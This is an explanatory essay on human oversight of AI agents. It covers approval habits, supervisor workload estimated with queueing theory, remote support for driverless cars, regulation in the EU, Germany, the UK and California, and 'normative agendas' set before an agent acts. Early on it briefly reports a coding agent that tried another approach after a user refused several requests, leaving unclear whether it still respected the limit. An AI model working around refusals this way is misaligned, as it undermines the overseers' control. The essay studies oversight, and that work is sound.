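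*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that a high approval rate can also come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than from growing trust. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. Refusing a single step doesn't tell the agent what was wrong with it. If the recruiter rejects an email because the agent misread a diploma, the rejection alone doesn't prevent the agent from misreading the next one.

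As users gain experience, they seem to move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop" rather than stopping oversight. According to jc-aiwiki, the share of sessions in which they let Claude Code act without asking rises from 20% to over 40%, but the rate at which they interrupt it also rises, from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to, but reviews each item himself if the work affects other teams. He can do that because he knows which work is sensitive, which a new recruiter might not know.

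### One supervisor, many vehicles

Companies that run driverless vehicles already use a few people to support a large fleet. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February the company had about 70 human remote assistance agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The agents answer questions that the vehicles send, usually within seconds, and then return to a shared pool. They don't watch the vehicles continuously.

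In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, received one such answer that was wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an empty car that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. The car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt.

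The car had acted correctly until the agent gave it the wrong answer. To answer properly, the agent needed a clear and current view of the bus, knowledge of the local traffic rule, and an understanding that "No" would send the car forward. Investigators haven't yet established why the agent got it wrong. Waymo says its vehicles can reject unsafe advice, but this one followed the agent's answer.

The number of vehicles one person can handle depends on how often the vehicles request help. All seven companies that US Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose this figure, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without it, the ratio of 43 vehicles to one person could mean long idle periods or constant pressure.

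Filling up a supervisor's time causes trouble well before she runs out of it. If requests arrive at random and she handles them one at a time, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait:

wait = t × u / (1 - u)

Here t is the average time per request and u is the share of her time spent on requests. Suppose she oversees several hiring agents, each sending her eight flagged actions an hour that take 20 seconds each. With ten agents she is busy 44% of the time, and a request waits 16 seconds on average. With 20 agents the average wait is nearly three minutes, and with 22 it is almost 15 minutes. She would probably start to hurry, even though requests would still take up less than all of her time.

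A shared pool like Waymo's shortens the wait because anyone who is free can take the next request. But the formula also assumes that requests are unrelated. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights and left Waymo cars stopped in the road. A shared cause like this can produce more requests at once than a pool staffed for an ordinary day can answer. A hiring agent that suddenly received 200 applications in an unfamiliar format could overwhelm the recruiter in the same way.

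The companies' letters to the senator contain two useful remedies. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the truck company Aurora explains that a truck should stay safe if nobody answers its request, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Zoox writes that it tracks how busy its supervisors are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary. An employer could likewise hold all rejections until someone answers, instead of using the setting that rejects applicants after 48 hours of silence, and slow the agent down when the queue grows.

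### What the rules for remote supervision require

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a human "technical supervisor" who can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres. When the vehicle can't continue by itself, it must propose possible manoeuvres and supply the data the supervisor needs to judge them. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators responsible for detecting and responding to problems on driverless journeys, but leaves much of the detail to regulations.

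California's 2018 rules for driverless testing require a communication link that gives the remote operator the vehicle's location and status and lets the operator talk to passengers (California Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). A 2024 law added that a remote operator must be able to immobilise a vehicle.

Under the rules of April 2026, companies must also report each time a driverless vehicle gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive it away. The report covers how long it was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's vehicles stopped at once. The regulator can respond by cutting the company's fleet, hours or area of operation. This lets it reduce the number of vehicles when supervisors can't cope, without having to decide in advance how many supervisors are enough.

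China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, though it has since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress. A ratio is easy for an inspector to check, but three vehicles that constantly need help are harder to supervise than 40 that rarely do. A fixed ratio also goes out of date as the software improves. A limit on how long vehicles wait for an answer would adapt better, provided the regulator also checked whether the answers were right, since otherwise the quickest way to comply would be to answer "No" without looking.

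### When is an agent high-risk?

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent fits the Act's definition of an AI system, and that its use determines how strictly the Act treats it. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk. A customer service agent becomes high-risk if it takes part in certain credit or insurance decisions, but coding isn't on the list of high-risk uses. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that an agent can also be high-risk through a product that has its own EU safety laws. Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, so it doesn't cover most of the coding agents that have supplied the evidence on approval habits.

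General office agents are harder to classify. An employer might buy one to manage calendars and then ask it to shortlist job applicants. That would change the agent's intended purpose, so the employer would probably take on the provider's duties, including the duty to design for oversight, perhaps without noticing.

Lawyers disagree about how well the Act fits high-risk agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it rests on the tacit assumption that systems have clear boundaries, stable risks and well-defined human roles. They think its approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people, and they want policymakers to change course. Nannini and colleagues think the existing framework addresses the risks in principle, since its definition of an AI system covers "varying levels of autonomy". But they conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's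 requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace.

The wording of Article 14 partly supports each side. The abilities to understand a system's limits, monitor it and stop it don't depend on any single output, but interpreting, disregarding or reversing an output requires something a person can examine. A score of 31 is easy to examine, but an agent's output may be an email that the accountant has already read. The recruiter can send an apology but can't reverse the message, and by then the interview slots may be gone.

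One way to reconcile the text with agents is to require the provider to delay irreversible steps until the overseer has had a real chance to object. The agent would keep most of its speed because it could still read, search and draft freely. The provider would have to decide which of the 400 actions an hour count as irreversible, but it has little official help. The draft European standard has a clause on cases where real-time intervention is infeasible, and as of early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, according to Nannini and colleagues.

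### Judging behaviour in advance

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, September 2026) proposes moving much of the overseer's work to before the agent acts. In its example, an agent handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approves every message, she loses the benefit of having an agent, but if she reviews only overall patterns, she may discover too late that it has revealed unpublished work to a journalist.

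One proposal is for the overseer to set out a "normative agenda" before the agent starts work. It contains rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter to her. The agent then works within this agenda. Afterwards she inspects the records and the agent's justifications, and revises the agenda for the next round. The proposal keeps reactive oversight, because the agent must stop and involve her when those conditions are met.

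A manager who delegates to an employee does something similar, but the employee knows the organisation's unwritten norms and can say whether she has understood an instruction. Baum and colleagues argue that people cannot count on this with an AI agent, so they have to make their plans and values explicit. For the hiring agent, the recruiter might write: "Never reject anyone whose qualifications you could not verify. Send me the file." This instruction could keep the agent from rejecting the accountant, and writing it would take less time than reviewing 400 actions.

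It could also fail at each of the four points Baum and colleagues identify. The recruiter might never think of foreign diplomas (specification). The agent might not recognise the accountant's diploma as a diploma, and so not treat it as unverified (translation). The agent might reject her despite the rule (compliance). The recruiter might overlook the case in the records (inspection). Translation already causes problems in practice. Anthropic's filter works from written rules about what to block and allow, and most of the misses the company examined came from misreading what the user had authorised.

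The proposal also fits awkwardly with the Dagstuhl definition, under which oversight typically happens while the system is running. Writing rules beforehand looks more like design or training. Baum and colleagues reply that each task an agent carries out has its own phases of instruction, action and inspection, all within the period of use. This is persuasive for a research leader who instructs her own assistant every day, but less so for a recruiter who never changes the provider's default rules.

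Her responsibility would grow as well. Baum and colleagues argue that whoever sets the agenda must answer for what the agent does, even if she isn't at fault, because she could have taken precautions. They mean a moral duty to explain and respond, not legal liability. But an employer could misuse the idea to make the recruiter a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame for an agent she didn't choose. Holding her responsible seems fair only if she can change the rules, narrow the agent's permissions and refuse to let it run.

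The argument is philosophical and offers no test of whether agendas prevent more errors than approvals do. The employer could test this before the agent contacts anyone by running the agent on a few hundred old applications with outgoing mail switched off. If some of those applicants had foreign diplomas, the recruiter could see how many of them the agent would have rejected under her rules, and rewrite the rules.
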